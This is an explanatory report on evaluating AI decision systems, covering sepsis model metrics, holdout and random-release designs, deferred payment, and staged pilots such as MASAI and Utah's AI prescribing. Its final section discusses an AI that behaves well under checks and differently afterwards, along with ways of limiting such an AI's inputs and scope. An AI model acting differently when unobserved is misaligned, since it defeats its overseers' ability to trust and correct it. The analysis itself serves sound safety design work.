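The study also counts a patient with sepsis as not having it if nobody orders a culture and antibiotics, so it can't show whether the model finds cases that clinicians missed. An alert could prompt a doctor to order both, which would make the alert more likely to look right. The researchers found that sepsis rates did not change after hospitals introduced the new version, which suggests that this effect was small. Studies at two other health systems, which hid the scores from clinicians, found similar AUROCs of 0.89 and 0.86.

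### One model, three definitions of sepsis

At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues compared one set of scores with three definitions of sepsis. They covered 198,494 visits between March and August 2024:

| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Research and building models | 5,832 | 0.89 |
| SEP-1 | Reporting on hospital quality in the US | 2,366 | 0.94 |
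| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 |

A hospital comparing AUROCs of 0.94 and 0.85 could be looking at the same model measured against two definitions of sepsis. The definition that gave the highest AUROC also didn't give the most reliable alerts. At any given score, an alert was more likely to be right under Sepsis-3 than under SEP-1, partly because Sepsis-3 counted more than twice as many cases.

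None of these definitions necessarily marks the moment when a warning would be most useful. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025) surveyed 153 clinicians at three medical centres about when they would start treatment, and found that their answers did not match the onset times that models learn to predict.

Results were mixed for predictions made before treatment. For Sepsis-3, the AUROC did not fall when Dutta and colleagues used only predictions made before doctors ordered blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, but it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only those made before the first lactate test. The second restriction may be the stricter check, because in Kamran and colleagues' study the lactate test was often the first sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. However, the four-site study found almost no drop before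 lactate tests, so how much earlier than doctors the new version detects sepsis may depend on the hospital or the method of analysis.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

A model that scores a patient every 15 minutes can make hundreds of predictions for that patient. Researchers can evaluate it per patient or per prediction, and the results can be very different.

*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) evaluated a sepsis model both by patient and by prediction, using the same data. The study, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, covered 31,951 visits to three hospitals near Boston, and sepsis occurred in 3.3% of the visits. The hospitals had not retrained the model on their own patients, and clinicians did not see its scores.

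| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Did the score rise before the patient developed sepsis? | Will the patient develop sepsis in the next eight hours? |
| Scores used | For patients with sepsis, the highest in the eight hours before it began; for others, the highest of the whole stay | Every hour, the highest of the past two hours |
| AUROC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Alerts that were right | 14.5% | 4% |
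| False alerts for each correct one | 6 | 24 |

Both sets of figures can be correct because they measure different things. Suppose a very ill patient has a high score every hour for five days and then develops sepsis. Counted per patient, the model made one correct prediction, but counted per hourly prediction, only the last eight of its 120 warnings came within eight hours of the sepsis. The warnings correctly identified a patient at risk but didn't show clinicians when to act.

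The per-patient method also makes the model look better for reasons unrelated to the patient's illness. It ignores false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis, unless the alarms come in the last eight hours. Patients without sepsis typically left after 4.7 hours, so they had little time to get a high score by chance. Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues explain in *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026) that longer stays tend to produce higher maximum scores because they contain more scores. They tested a different model on 40,132 intensive care admissions in Berlin. Its AUROC was 0.67 when they counted every prediction and 0.61 when they used a single prediction six hours before onset. Counting every prediction had given an AUROC of 0.84 on data from the US hospital dataset used to build the model.

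The 0.62 found near Boston is probably towards the low end for Epic's second version. The four-site study found 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over the next 12 hours, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours, but both studies tested models that hospitals had retrained locally. The studies agree much more closely on false alarms. In the four-site study, only 3% to 5% of high scores came within 12 hours of sepsis, so staff would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case.

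The per-prediction figures matter most to a nurse who has to respond to each alert. At 4%, she would check 25 patients to find one who was about to develop sepsis, and she might reasonably start to ignore the alerts. The per-patient figures are more relevant if the hospital puts patients on a watch list for the rest of their stay after their first alert, because staff then respond only once per patient.

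Many hospitals silence repeat alerts for several hours. Wong, Currey and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts, although it doesn't make the remaining ones more accurate. But silencing can hide a correct alert. If a nurse dismisses a false alarm at 2:00 and further alerts are silenced until 10:00, she gets no warning of sepsis that begins at 9:00. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour silence after each alert, the AUROC per prediction fell to 0.53, barely better than guessing.

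### Accurate alerts and better outcomes

As with Wisconsin's dropout warnings, these accuracy figures don't measure whether anyone was better off. Even an inaccurate model can help if it leads a hospital to organise its care better.

The first version may be an example of this. AJMC's *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes*, by a team that introduced Epic's early warning system, describes a randomised test with about 600 patients over five months. One group received standard care, and the other received the same care plus the alerts, which also went to pharmacists. The team reports that the alerts led to faster antibiotics and better outcomes. Epic (2021) publicised what is probably the same study three months after the Michigan results, adding that harmful treatment did not increase.

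These results are consistent with Michigan's. A model that only repeats a doctor's suspicion gives the doctor no new information, but it could still alert a pharmacist and shorten the time between ordering a drug and giving it. The benefit might then come mainly from the pharmacists, and a simple message sent whenever a doctor ordered antibiotics for suspected sepsis might have worked as well. The team also says that after five months it seemed unethical to withhold the system from other patients. If the team stopped the test early because the results looked good, it probably overestimated the benefit, since early results are more likely to look good by luck.

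Other hospitals may not see the same benefit. Kamran and colleagues cite a study that found patients with sepsis did not receive antibiotics sooner when a hospital used the first version. The four-site study of the second version was not designed to measure effects on deaths, and the paper describes this as a question that still needs research.

### How quickly a hospital could have known

A hospital could have found the first version's low accuracy within weeks. The margin of error for an AUROC depends mostly on the number of true cases. By the standard formula, about 45 cases of sepsis are enough for an 80% chance of distinguishing a true AUROC of 0.63 from 0.76, the lowest figure Epic reported. Michigan had about eight cases a day in the 2021 study, so it would have seen 45 in six days. Even with another two weeks for most of those patients to go home, it could have had an answer in less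 than a month, after about 2,400 hospital stays. A small hospital with one case a week would need most of a year, but it could pool its results with other hospitals.

A quick check could still have confirmed Epic's figures if the hospital had used Epic's definition of sepsis or counted scores that rose after doctors had acted. To exclude those later scores, the hospital had to use only predictions made before the first order for a test or treatment. This takes no extra time because the records include the time of each order.

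Few hospitals seem to have tried, and Wong, Currey and colleagues say that health systems commonly adopt such tools without validating them internally. Epic's own results were in what the 2021 researchers called "confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Epic disputed that this was secret and said customers could see the full formula, its inputs and the accuracy figures. But outside researchers were not customers, and customers who read the documents would have seen figures based on Epic's definition.

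In *The Epic Sepsis Model Falls Short*, an editorial published with the Michigan study, Habib, Lin and Grant (2021) stressed the importance of external validation. Fierce Healthcare reports that they wanted health systems to support data scientists who could do this work. They also warned that hospitals might be unable to check more complex models, in which case developers would be responsible for publishing their results or sharing data and code.

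Testing improved somewhat with the second version. Mass General Brigham ran it on live patients for almost six months, without showing anyone the scores, before considering whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues calculated its accuracy for each week of that period and found no decline. A hospital can keep tracking weekly accuracy after it turns on the alerts, but the alerts may then affect which patients get the cultures and antibiotics used to define sepsis.

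Singh called in 2021 for more regulatory oversight of clinical software. US quality reporting already gives hospitals a reason to care about sepsis, but its SEP-1 measure assesses how they treat sepsis, not how well their software predicts it. A hospital with a poor model can therefore do well on SEP-1 if its doctors recognise sepsis without the model's help.

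## Holding back cases and payment

A company can hold back some cases from an agent to get evidence about how well it decides. It can also hold back some of the payment for the agent's work, which gives the people behind the agent a reason to make it decide well.

### Three ways to hold back cases

| Design | What the company does | Question it answers | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random holdout group | Recruiters fill randomly chosen vacancies the old way | Do results improve when the agent decides? | Which individual decisions were wrong |
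| Shadow mode | The agent decides on live cases, but nobody acts on its decisions | What would the agent decide, and where does it disagree with people? | What acting on its decisions would have caused |
| Random release | The company accepts a random few of the cases the agent rejects | How many rejections are mistakes? | Whether the agent is better than the old method |

A holdout group is the most direct way to find out whether the agent helps, because both groups face the same job market and the comparison includes any effect the agent has on the results. A smaller holdout delays the change for fewer vacancies but makes the comparison less precise. If the agent and recruiters each fill half the vacancies, the company needs about 7,700 hires to detect a rise in failures from 10% to 12%. If recruiters fill only one in ten, it needs about 20,000, which would take more than eight years at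 200 hires a month.

Shadow mode is a good test of a prediction because the agent can't influence the result. Mass General Brigham ran Epic's second sepsis model this way for almost six months. In the earlier hospital alarm example, shadow mode would show that 60 of 100 flagged patients get worse without extra care, but not that responding to the alarm prevents 45 of those cases, because nobody responds.

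It is less informative about choices between people. Suppose recruiters and an agent both pick a candidate for each of 1,000 vacancies, and the company always hires the recruiters' choice. They agree on 700 vacancies, and 58 of those hires fail. They disagree on the other 300, where 42 of the recruiters' choices fail, so the recruiters' overall failure rate is 10%. Nobody knows how many of the agent's choices for those 300 vacancies would have failed, so its overall rate could be anywhere from 5.8% to 35.8%.

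Shadow mode does show where an experiment would be most useful. The company learns nothing by randomising the 700 vacancies where both methods pick the same person, so it can randomise only the disagreements. If the agent's true overall failure rate is 12%, then where the two disagree, the agent's choices fail 20.7% of the time and the recruiters' choices fail 14% of the time. Detecting that gap takes about 500 hires in each group, so the company would need about 3,300 vacancies, instead of the 7,700 it would need if it randomised them all. Until then, it would have to pay both the recruiters and the agent to consider every vacancy.

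### Releasing rejected cases at random

Suppose a screen rejects 10,000 cases. The company accepts 200 of them anyway, chosen at random, and 30 turn out to be good. About 15% of the rejections are therefore wrong, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 20%, or 1,000 to 2,000 cases. This recovers some of the results that selective labels hide, without assuming that rejected cases resemble accepted ones.

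When 15% of its rejections are errors, the screen rejects 85 bad cases for every 15 good ones. Accepting them all would make money only if the company gained more than 5.7 times as much from a good case as it lost on a bad one, so the error rate alone does not show that the screen is too strict.

Stripe, which processes online payments, has used random release to check its fraud model. The model scores each payment, and Stripe blocks those with high scores. Stripe normally learns about fraud when a cardholder disputes a payment, but nobody can dispute a blocked payment. Stripe's *How we built it* reports that its fraud product wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. Only about one payment in 1,000 is fraudulent, so about half of the blocked payments would be legitimate even if the model caught every fraud.

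Manapat explained the method with invented numbers in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about his work at Stripe. The model scores a million payments and would block the 100,000 that score above 50, but Stripe lets a random 5% of these through. Of the 5,000 released payments, 4,000 turn out to be fraud, so about 80% of the payments the model flags, or 80,000, are fraud. Another 10,000 fraudulent payments scored below 50 and went through, so the model flags about 89% of all fraud.

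Releasing every blocked payment with the same probability wastes money on near-certain fraud. Manapat's improved version releases many payments that score just above 50 and almost none that score 100. Stripe counts each released payment as 1/p payments, where p was its probability of release. A fraud released with a probability of 0.2 counts as five, because it represents itself and four similar ones that Stripe blocked. The company can set a budget for deliberate losses, such as $10,000 a month, and spend most of it near the cut-off, where the model is least certain.

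Stripe can use the same records to test any number of new models and cut-offs. For example, it can estimate what would happen if it blocked only payments scoring above 62. An ordinary A/B test, which splits live cases between two versions, compares only those two. Stripe also needs the records for retraining. Manapat described a model that performed much worse when retrained a year later, because the first model was already blocking payments when the new data was collected.

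The method is slow, since Stripe allows about 60 days for disputes to arrive. It also requires independent cases, but a thief may try the same card ten times in a row. Manapat solves this by releasing or blocking the whole checkout session. A payment with a 1 in 10,000 chance of release counts as 10,000 payments once released, so when Stripe calculated the model's accuracy over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped whenever one of these payments entered or left the window.

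### Hiring as exploration

A company can release the rejected cases it would learn the most from, instead of choosing them at random. Li, Raymond and Bergman (2025), in *Hiring as Exploration*, applied this idea to 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science at a large US company. Recruiters there rejected 95% of applicants on their résumés alone.

The researchers compared two models for choosing which applicants to interview. A standard model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The exploring model adds a bonus for uncertainty, so it ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate. In a simple version, the score is the prediction plus its standard error. If one applicant has a predicted chance of 20% with a standard error of 2 points, and another has 17% with a standard error of 8, their scores are 22 and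 25. The exploring model picks the second, whose prediction may be less certain because the company has seen few people with that background. Both models then learn from the interview results.

| Who picks applicants for interview | Share of those picked whom the firm eventually hires | Black or Hispanic share of those picked |
|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 9.4% |
| Standard model | 32% | 4.2% |
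| Exploring model | 27% | 24.3% |

Exploring produced five fewer hires per 100 interviews than the standard model because some interviews went to less familiar applicants to gather data on them. It still did much better than the recruiters. The standard model selected even fewer Black and Hispanic applicants for interviews than the recruiters did, and a model that rarely selects applicants from a group yields little data that could show it has underrated them.

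The two models' hiring rates are estimates from old records. The company never interviewed many of the applicants the models chose, so the researchers inferred their results from those of similar applicants it did interview. They checked this partly by using the random assignment of applications to recruiters. Applicants picked by strict recruiters did no better than those picked by lenient ones, which suggests that recruiters weren't spotting good applicants through information missing from the data. Li and colleagues say an experiment randomising the three methods would be ideal.

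Being hired is also an early measure. The researchers had performance ratings and promotions for only a few hires. These were more closely related to the two models' scores than to a model of the recruiters' choices, but this is weak evidence that the models pick people who do the job better.

Exploration can't replace random release as a check on errors. An exploring agent picks unusual applicants, so their success rate is a poor guide to how everyone else it rejected would have done. A company could use most of its spare interviews for exploration and keep a few for applicants chosen at random.

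### The ethics of random assignment

People may object that they deserve a decision on their merits. In a randomised experiment, chance determines whether a recruiter or an agent considers an applicant, and the applicant may never have agreed to take part. The objection is strongest when there is already good reason to think one method is better. The team that ran a randomised test of Epic's sepsis alerts came to feel after five months that withholding the alerts was unethical.

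The usual reply in medicine is that random assignment is acceptable while experts are uncertain which option is better, a state called *equipoise*. Doctors then don't knowingly give anyone the worse option. The alternative is to give everyone the same option, which may be the worse one. Late results prolong this uncertainty, so the reply applies for longer.

Uncertainty about which option is better justifies a holdout group more than it justifies releasing payments at random. A company may not know whether its agent or its recruiters choose better people, but it knows that a payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraud. If a released payment is fraudulent, the shop that made the sale normally loses the money, and it didn't choose to join the experiment. The organisation running the experiment should therefore cover such losses and release mainly borderline cases.

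It can also release a case to another check instead of a final decision. For example, an applicant released from a résumé screen gets an interview, and the company can still turn them down. A hospital has no equally mild way to learn what happens to very ill patients who go untreated.

### Withholding payment

Suppose a vendor's agent fills customer support jobs for $1,000 a hire, and 10% of the hires fail within six months. The company can make the payment depend on the result in several ways:

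| Arrangement | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred pay | The company pays $600 at once and $400 after six months if the hire succeeds | The vendor has to trust the company to pay |
| Clawback | The company pays $1,000 at once, and the vendor returns $400 if the hire fails | The vendor may have spent the money or gone out of business |
| Escrow | The company pays $600 to the vendor and $400 to a third party, which holds it until the result is known | The third party charges a fee, and the two sides may dispute what counts as failure |
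| Outcome pricing | The company pays $1,111 for each hire who succeeds and nothing for the others | The vendor bears the whole risk, including bad luck |

All of these can give the vendor too little incentive. With $400 at stake on each hire, the vendor loses an average of $40 a hire if 10% fail and $60 if 15% fail, so it saves only $20 a hire by keeping the rate at 10%. If each failure costs the company $10,000, the lower rate saves the company $500 a hire. To give the vendor the same incentive, the contract would have to put $10,000 at stake on every hire, ten times the vendor's fee.

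Both sides can also manipulate the result. A vendor that is paid only for successes may avoid unusual applicants, which is the opposite of exploration. The company could dismiss someone in the fifth month to avoid paying the vendor.

A company can combine the two kinds of holdback by basing the vendor's payment on the difference in failure rates between the agent's hires and a holdout group. If a recession raised both rates to 15%, the vendor would not lose pay because of it. However, with 100 hires in each group, luck alone would typically move the difference by about four percentage points, so at a small company the payment would depend mostly on luck.

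### When waiting is worth the cost

In *Only Time Will Tell*, Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp (2021) examine when to pay someone for a decision whose effects appear gradually. Paying later allows more to be learned about the decision, but it costs more because people usually value money less when it comes later. Their 2019 working paper gives examples such as loans, venture capital investments, and research that produces patents or citations only years later.

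In the model, an agent secretly chooses between high and low effort, and the employer can pay more for good results but can't fine the agent for bad ones. Suppose a bank wants a loan officer to check borrowers carefully, which costs the officer $10,000 worth of effort. The bank promises a bonus if the loans have had no serious problems after t years. In this simple case, the expected cost of the cheapest bonus that makes care worthwhile is:

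cost = effort × e^((r_A − r_B)t) / (1 − p_L/p_H)

The chance of no problems by year t is p_H if the officer is careful and p_L if the officer is careless. The officer's yearly discount rate is r_A and the bank's is r_B. If the officer's rate is ten percentage points higher, the costs might look like this:

| Years until the bonus | No problems, careful officer | No problems, careless officer | What the bonus must be worth to the officer today | Expected cost to the bank today |
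|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 95% | $250,000 | $274,000 |
| 3 | 97% | 80% | $59,000 | $77,000 |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | $40,000 | $63,000 |
| 7 | 93% | 66% | $37,000 | $69,000 |

After one year, taking care raises the officer's chance of a bonus by only four percentage points, so the bonus has to be very large. After five years, the difference is 25 points. Waiting another two years adds little information and makes the bonus more expensive because the officer is impatient, so five years is the best of these dates.

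A single payment date is best when the officer has poor alternatives. If the bank has to offer generous pay to recruit an officer, two dates may be better, because the early payment helps attract the officer and the later one rewards care. An officer who dislikes risk should get payments spread over more dates, and the standard for earning the same pay should rise over time.

Early results can even be misleading. In one of the working paper's examples, a short-term choice succeeds half the time in every period. If the long-term choice succeeds 10% of the time in the first period and gradually improves, it may not overtake the short-term one until the seventh period. A bonus based on the first few periods would reward the short-term choice.

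### Bankers' bonuses

The best-known attempt to apply this idea is in bankers' pay. *The Economics of Deferral and Clawback Requirements* (Hoffmann, Inderst and Opp, 2021) recounts how the 2007–08 financial crisis led the Financial Stability Board, an international body, to adopt principles for bankers' pay in 2009. The researchers' 2019 slides quote Mark Carney of the Bank of England as saying that pay schemes had "overvalued the present and heavily discounted the future".

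According to the slides, the minimum period is three years for deferral and seven for clawback, and 1,641 people are affected at Barclays alone. If a banker approves loans that go bad in year five, a bonus deferred for three years has already been paid out, but the bank can still try to claw it back. These figures are from 2019, and UK regulators have since shortened the deferral period for senior bankers.

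Forcing banks to wait longer before paying bankers does not always make bankers more careful. The 2022 published version of the paper finds that moderate deferral reliably increases effort to manage risk only if the banker has good enough alternatives elsewhere. Otherwise, the effect depends on how quickly information arrives. Strict deferral requirements always backfire in the model.

The loan officer's bonus shows how this could happen. If careful lending is worth $65,000 to the bank, it will pay an expected $63,000 for it through a bonus paid after five years. A rule that makes the bank wait seven years raises the cost to $69,000, so the bank would do better to offer no bonus for care. Regulators may still want the careful lending, because a bank's failure also harms people outside the bank.

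### Whom the money influences

Kolt (2026) argues in the law review article *Governing AI Agents* that pay for performance may not work for AI agents because they don't necessarily have the self-interest it relies on. Developers might be able to build in a desire for money, but this would create a conflict of interest between the agent and the person it works for. Kolt adds that AI agents often cause harm because they can't do the task well, and a bonus would not make them more capable. Fines and damage to reputation have the same weakness.

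Training can still change an agent's behaviour by rewarding good results, but a payment contract works only through people and companies that care about money. Kolt proposes dividing liability among those who develop, deploy and use an agent according to their ability to prevent harm and their resources to put it right. He rejects dividing it by how much control each exercised, because companies could then escape liability by leaving their agents unsupervised. The same reasoning helps to decide whose money to hold back.

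The *developer* can change the model and knows how it was tested, including which versions failed. Deferred payment gives the developer a reason to fix faults before release. If the model is retired within a year, the final payment comes too late to improve it, but the prospect of losing that payment can still affect the developer's earlier decisions. The developer has less influence over how customers use the agent, so it may reasonably refuse to bear losses caused by bad instructions or a poorly chosen cut-off.

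The *deployer*, such as the company that sets up a hiring agent, controls those instructions and can stop using the agent. A bad hire already hurts the deployer, so withholding its money would often add little incentive. It has less incentive to prevent harm to others, such as rejected applicants. A manager at the company who earns a bonus for faster hiring this year may also not care about failures next year. Deferring part of that bonus could do more than deferring the vendor's fee.

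An *insurer* can cover losses that a small vendor couldn't repay, and it can refuse cover unless the company runs a holdout group or limits how many decisions the agent makes. But it needs results to set a fair premium, so for a new agent it has to guess. If 100 insured companies use the same model and it has a hidden fault, they may all claim at once, and the insurer then can't rely on premiums from companies whose agents did well to pay for those whose agents did badly. This risk is less common with human recruiters.

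## Committing in stages

A company can also give an agent authority in steps, with each step depending on evidence from the one before. This approach, called *staged commitment*, lets the company learn more before it does something it can't easily undo, such as dismissing the recruiters the agent would replace.

### What a pilot is worth

Suppose a company thinks an agent is equally likely to be better or worse than its recruiters. If it delegated all its hiring, the company would gain 10 if the agent is better and lose 12 if it is worse, for an average loss of 1. The company could first run a pilot on a tenth of its vacancies, at an extra cost of 0.5. The pilot would signal whether the agent is better, and the signal would be right with probability q.

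The pilot itself gains 1 or loses 1.2, an average loss of 0.1, so with the extra cost it loses 0.6. The company then delegates the other nine-tenths only if the signal is good. A better agent gets a good signal with probability q and gains 9. A worse agent gets one by mistake with probability 1 − q and loses 10.8:

value = −0.6 + ½q × 9 − ½(1 − q) × 10.8 = 9.9q − 6

Stages help only as far as the early signal is informative. With a perfect signal, the plan is worth 3.9. Its value falls to 0.93 if the signal is right 70% of the time, and to zero at about 61%. If the signal is no better than a coin toss, the plan is worth −1.05, slightly worse than delegating everything at once.

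The signal's accuracy, q, depends on how many results the pilot produces. Suppose 10% of the recruiters' hires fail within six months, and the agent's rate is either 8% or 12%. If the company approves the agent when fewer than 10% of the pilot's hires fail, it will be right about 61% of the time with 16 hires, 68% with 50, 75% with 100 and 91% with 400. These figures assume the company waits six months for the last result. If it decides after one month, it has to use an early measure, and q may be much lower.

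### Looking at the results more than once

A company running a pilot will want to check the results as they arrive. But if it tests for a difference at the 5% level each time, it will get too many false alarms, because every test is another chance for a significant result to occur by luck. If the agent and the recruiters are equally good, a single test gives a false alarm 5% of the time. The chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14% with five evenly spaced tests and about 25% with twenty.

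*Group-sequential boundaries* correct this by demanding stronger evidence at each look, so that the chance of a false alarm over all the looks together is 5%. Two common sets are named after the statisticians who devised them. The table shows how large the test statistic must be for the company to stop, if it looks five times on the way to 3,800 results in each group:

| Look | Results in each group | No correction | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
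|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 760 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 4.56 |
| 2 | 1,520 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 3.23 |
| 3 | 2,280 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.63 |
| 4 | 3,040 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.28 |
| 5 | 3,800 | 1.96 | 2.41 | 2.04 |
| Chance of any false alarm | | 14% | 5% | 5% |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier to stop early, but the company needs about 23% more results in total to keep an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the O'Brien–Fleming boundary, the company needs only about 3% more, because the threshold is very strict at first and close to the usual threshold at the end.

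Checking in stages means the company doesn't have to guess in advance how bad the agent might be. If it ran a single test after 3,800 results, it would take 25 months to detect even an agent that doubled the failure rate to 20%. With five looks, such an agent would usually cross even the O'Brien–Fleming boundary at the first look, about ten months after the start. The company would still stop too late to prevent the 1,200 hires made during the six-month delay.

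The company can also set different boundaries for different decisions. A false alarm that pauses the agent for a month may do little damage, so weak evidence of harm could be enough to pause it. Giving the agent more authority should require stronger evidence, especially if the step is hard to reverse.

### The MASAI trial in three steps

The Swedish trial of AI-supported breast screening shows how long the most important evidence can take to arrive. The AI system gave each mammogram a risk score, and a second radiologist read only the higher-risk scans instead of all of them.

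The researchers published a safety analysis in 2023 and detection results in 2025. According to Lund University, these earlier reports found that the method was safe, detected 29% more cancers and reduced radiologists' reading work by 44%. If every scan had at least one reader, the 44% reduction means only about one scan in eight had a second.

An increase in detected cancers can be measured early, but it could mislead. Some of the extra cancers might grow too slowly to ever harm the woman, so she would be treated unnecessarily. Counting interval cancers is a better test of what screening missed, but it takes two years of follow-up.

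The final interval cancer rate, reported in 2026, was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it. Gommers and colleagues' sensitivity figures imply that screening detected about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without it. The group with AI support therefore had about 76 more detected cancers but only 11 fewer interval cancers. Most of the extra cancers would probably not have appeared within two years. Radiologists might have found some of them at the next screening, in which case AI gave those women an earlier diagnosis. Telling these cancers apart from the harmless ones would take even longer follow-up.

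The trial established *non-inferiority*, meaning it ruled out a 20% rise in interval cancers but did not show a reduction. HealthDay (2026) described this correctly, but Lund University reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). By the formula for comparing two rates, a trial would need nearly 600,000 women in each group to establish a 12% reduction, about 11 times as many as this one had.

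Non-inferiority was still enough to support a decision because the AI also saved a lot of work. Many Swedish regions had already started to introduce AI-supported screening when Lund University announced the results. Kristina Lång, who led the study, said the change mostly required adding software to existing IT systems. That makes the change easy to reverse at first, but reversing it would become harder if clinics cut radiologist posts and later needed two readers for every scan again.

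### AI prescription renewals in Utah

In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from the company Doctronic decides whether to renew prescriptions. A patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or label. The system checks a national prescription database and asks about symptoms, side effects and other drugs. It then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new treatment, change a dose or renew controlled drugs.

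The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases of review:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | Measures added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Share of requests approved, agreement with physicians, technical success |
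| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, afterwards | How often patients or pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month | Patient satisfaction, time to renewal |

Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) cited a report of a different rule, under which physicians would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* gives the same numbers as the agreement.

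The phases change after a fixed number of patients, and the review plan lists measures without setting a pass mark for any of them. The measures are also taken early. Agreement with a physician, for example, doesn't show whether a patient's blood pressure stayed under control. Doctronic must, however, report any harm it learns of, and the plan includes a yearly review of clinical outcomes.

In May, the state published results for the first five months. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the rest, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two considered the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases. The system referred the other 28% of requests to a physician,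 who considered 31% of these referrals too cautious.

If 1,000 patients each made one request in phase two and these rates stayed the same, the system would send out about 720 renewals. Neither physician would have approved about 22 of them on the information available, and nobody would review those until after they were sent. Not all of them would be dangerous, since a physician may withhold approval only to get a recent blood test.

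The agreement rates have other weaknesses. The physicians worked for Doctronic, although the state has begun an independent review. The physicians also relied on information the AI had gathered, so they could fail to notice that it hadn't asked an important question.

After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also reported that outside testers had found possible weaknesses when users deliberately tried to misuse the system, and that there was not yet robust evidence of benefits. The absence of incidents is reassuring but limited evidence. Even if none of the 250 patients in phase one was seriously harmed, the true rate of serious harm could be as high as about 1.2%. That rate would also describe the AI with a physician authorising every prescription, whereas phase two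 removes the physician's check before the drug is issued.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only after the state made it. The board called for immediate suspension, arguing that renewing a prescription requires a fresh clinical assessment. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) replied that a licensed physician was reviewing every refill in phase one. That answers the concern about current patients but not about later phases. After seven months, the pilot was still in phase one, and the state and the board had set up a joint working group.

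Utah announced three more health pilots on 5 October 2026. In one, run by Nolla Health, an AI can prescribe eight acne creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a physician reviews the first 100 patients' prescriptions before the AI sends them, reviews the next 400 patients' prescriptions weekly after they are sent, and then checks at least 10% a month. A physician chosen by the licensing board oversees the reviews.

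The other two pilots cover prescription refills and pelvic floor therapy. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) explains that licensed professionals will at first review the AI's refills and exercise plans. Both companies need written approval from regulators before they reduce this oversight. This rule is better than moving on after a fixed number of patients, provided the regulators look at results before they approve. Stevens's *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (2026) reports that evaluators from outside the companies will be involved, which addresses one weakness of Doctronic's early figures.

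### Limits on what an agent knows and how many people it treats

A pilot is less useful if the agent's aims might differ from those of the people who deploy it. An agent that behaved well while physicians checked everything could behave differently afterwards, so a good pilot result would be weak evidence of how it would behave in later stages. A June 2026 working paper by economists at MIT and Northwestern University studies limits that reduce the damage an agent can do even if nobody can tell whether it is aligned.

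In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model an AI that decides whom to treat. Treating someone who benefits is worth 1, treating someone who is harmed is worth −1, and treating nobody is worth 0. The AI's objective is either the same as its designer's or the exact opposite. The designer controls the share of people the AI must treat and how informative its inputs are.

In one of their examples, four-ninths of a group would benefit from treatment. Suppose the group has 900 people, of whom 400 would benefit, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8 and the best case a weight of 3/8:

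| Limits on the AI | Best case | Worst case | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats 400 people, unlimited inputs | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Treats 150 people, unlimited inputs | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Treats 150 people, limited inputs | +150 | −50 | +25 |

In the second row, the cap reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit equally. Fudenberg and Liang prove that with unlimited inputs, each extra unit of benefit in the best case always means one unit less in the worst case. A cap alone therefore can't make a bad trade-off good.

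In the last row, the designer limits the inputs so that they never identify anyone whose chance of benefiting is below one in three. An aligned AI can still find 150 people who are certain to benefit, because 250 of the other 750 would also benefit, which is exactly the one in three required. A hostile AI can no longer pick 150 people who would all be harmed. At worst, it picks 150 people of whom 50 benefit and 100 are harmed, for a net loss of 50.

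The best limits on what the AI can see are one-sided. If fewer than half of a group would benefit from treatment, the designer should let the AI see anything that identifies people who need it but restrict information that identifies people it would harm. If more than half would benefit, the usual choice is to treat everyone and the AI's job is to find the exceptions, so the designer should let it see anything that identifies people treatment would harm and restrict information that identifies people who need it.

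The paper also shows where to delegate first. In another example, the chance of benefit is 44% for patients aged 18–39, 70% for those aged 40–75 and 10% for older patients. As the designer becomes more cautious, they should stop relying on the AI first for the oldest group, then the middle group, and last the youngest. For the youngest group, treating everyone and treating no one are almost equally good choices, so the AI's information can add the most relative to the risk.

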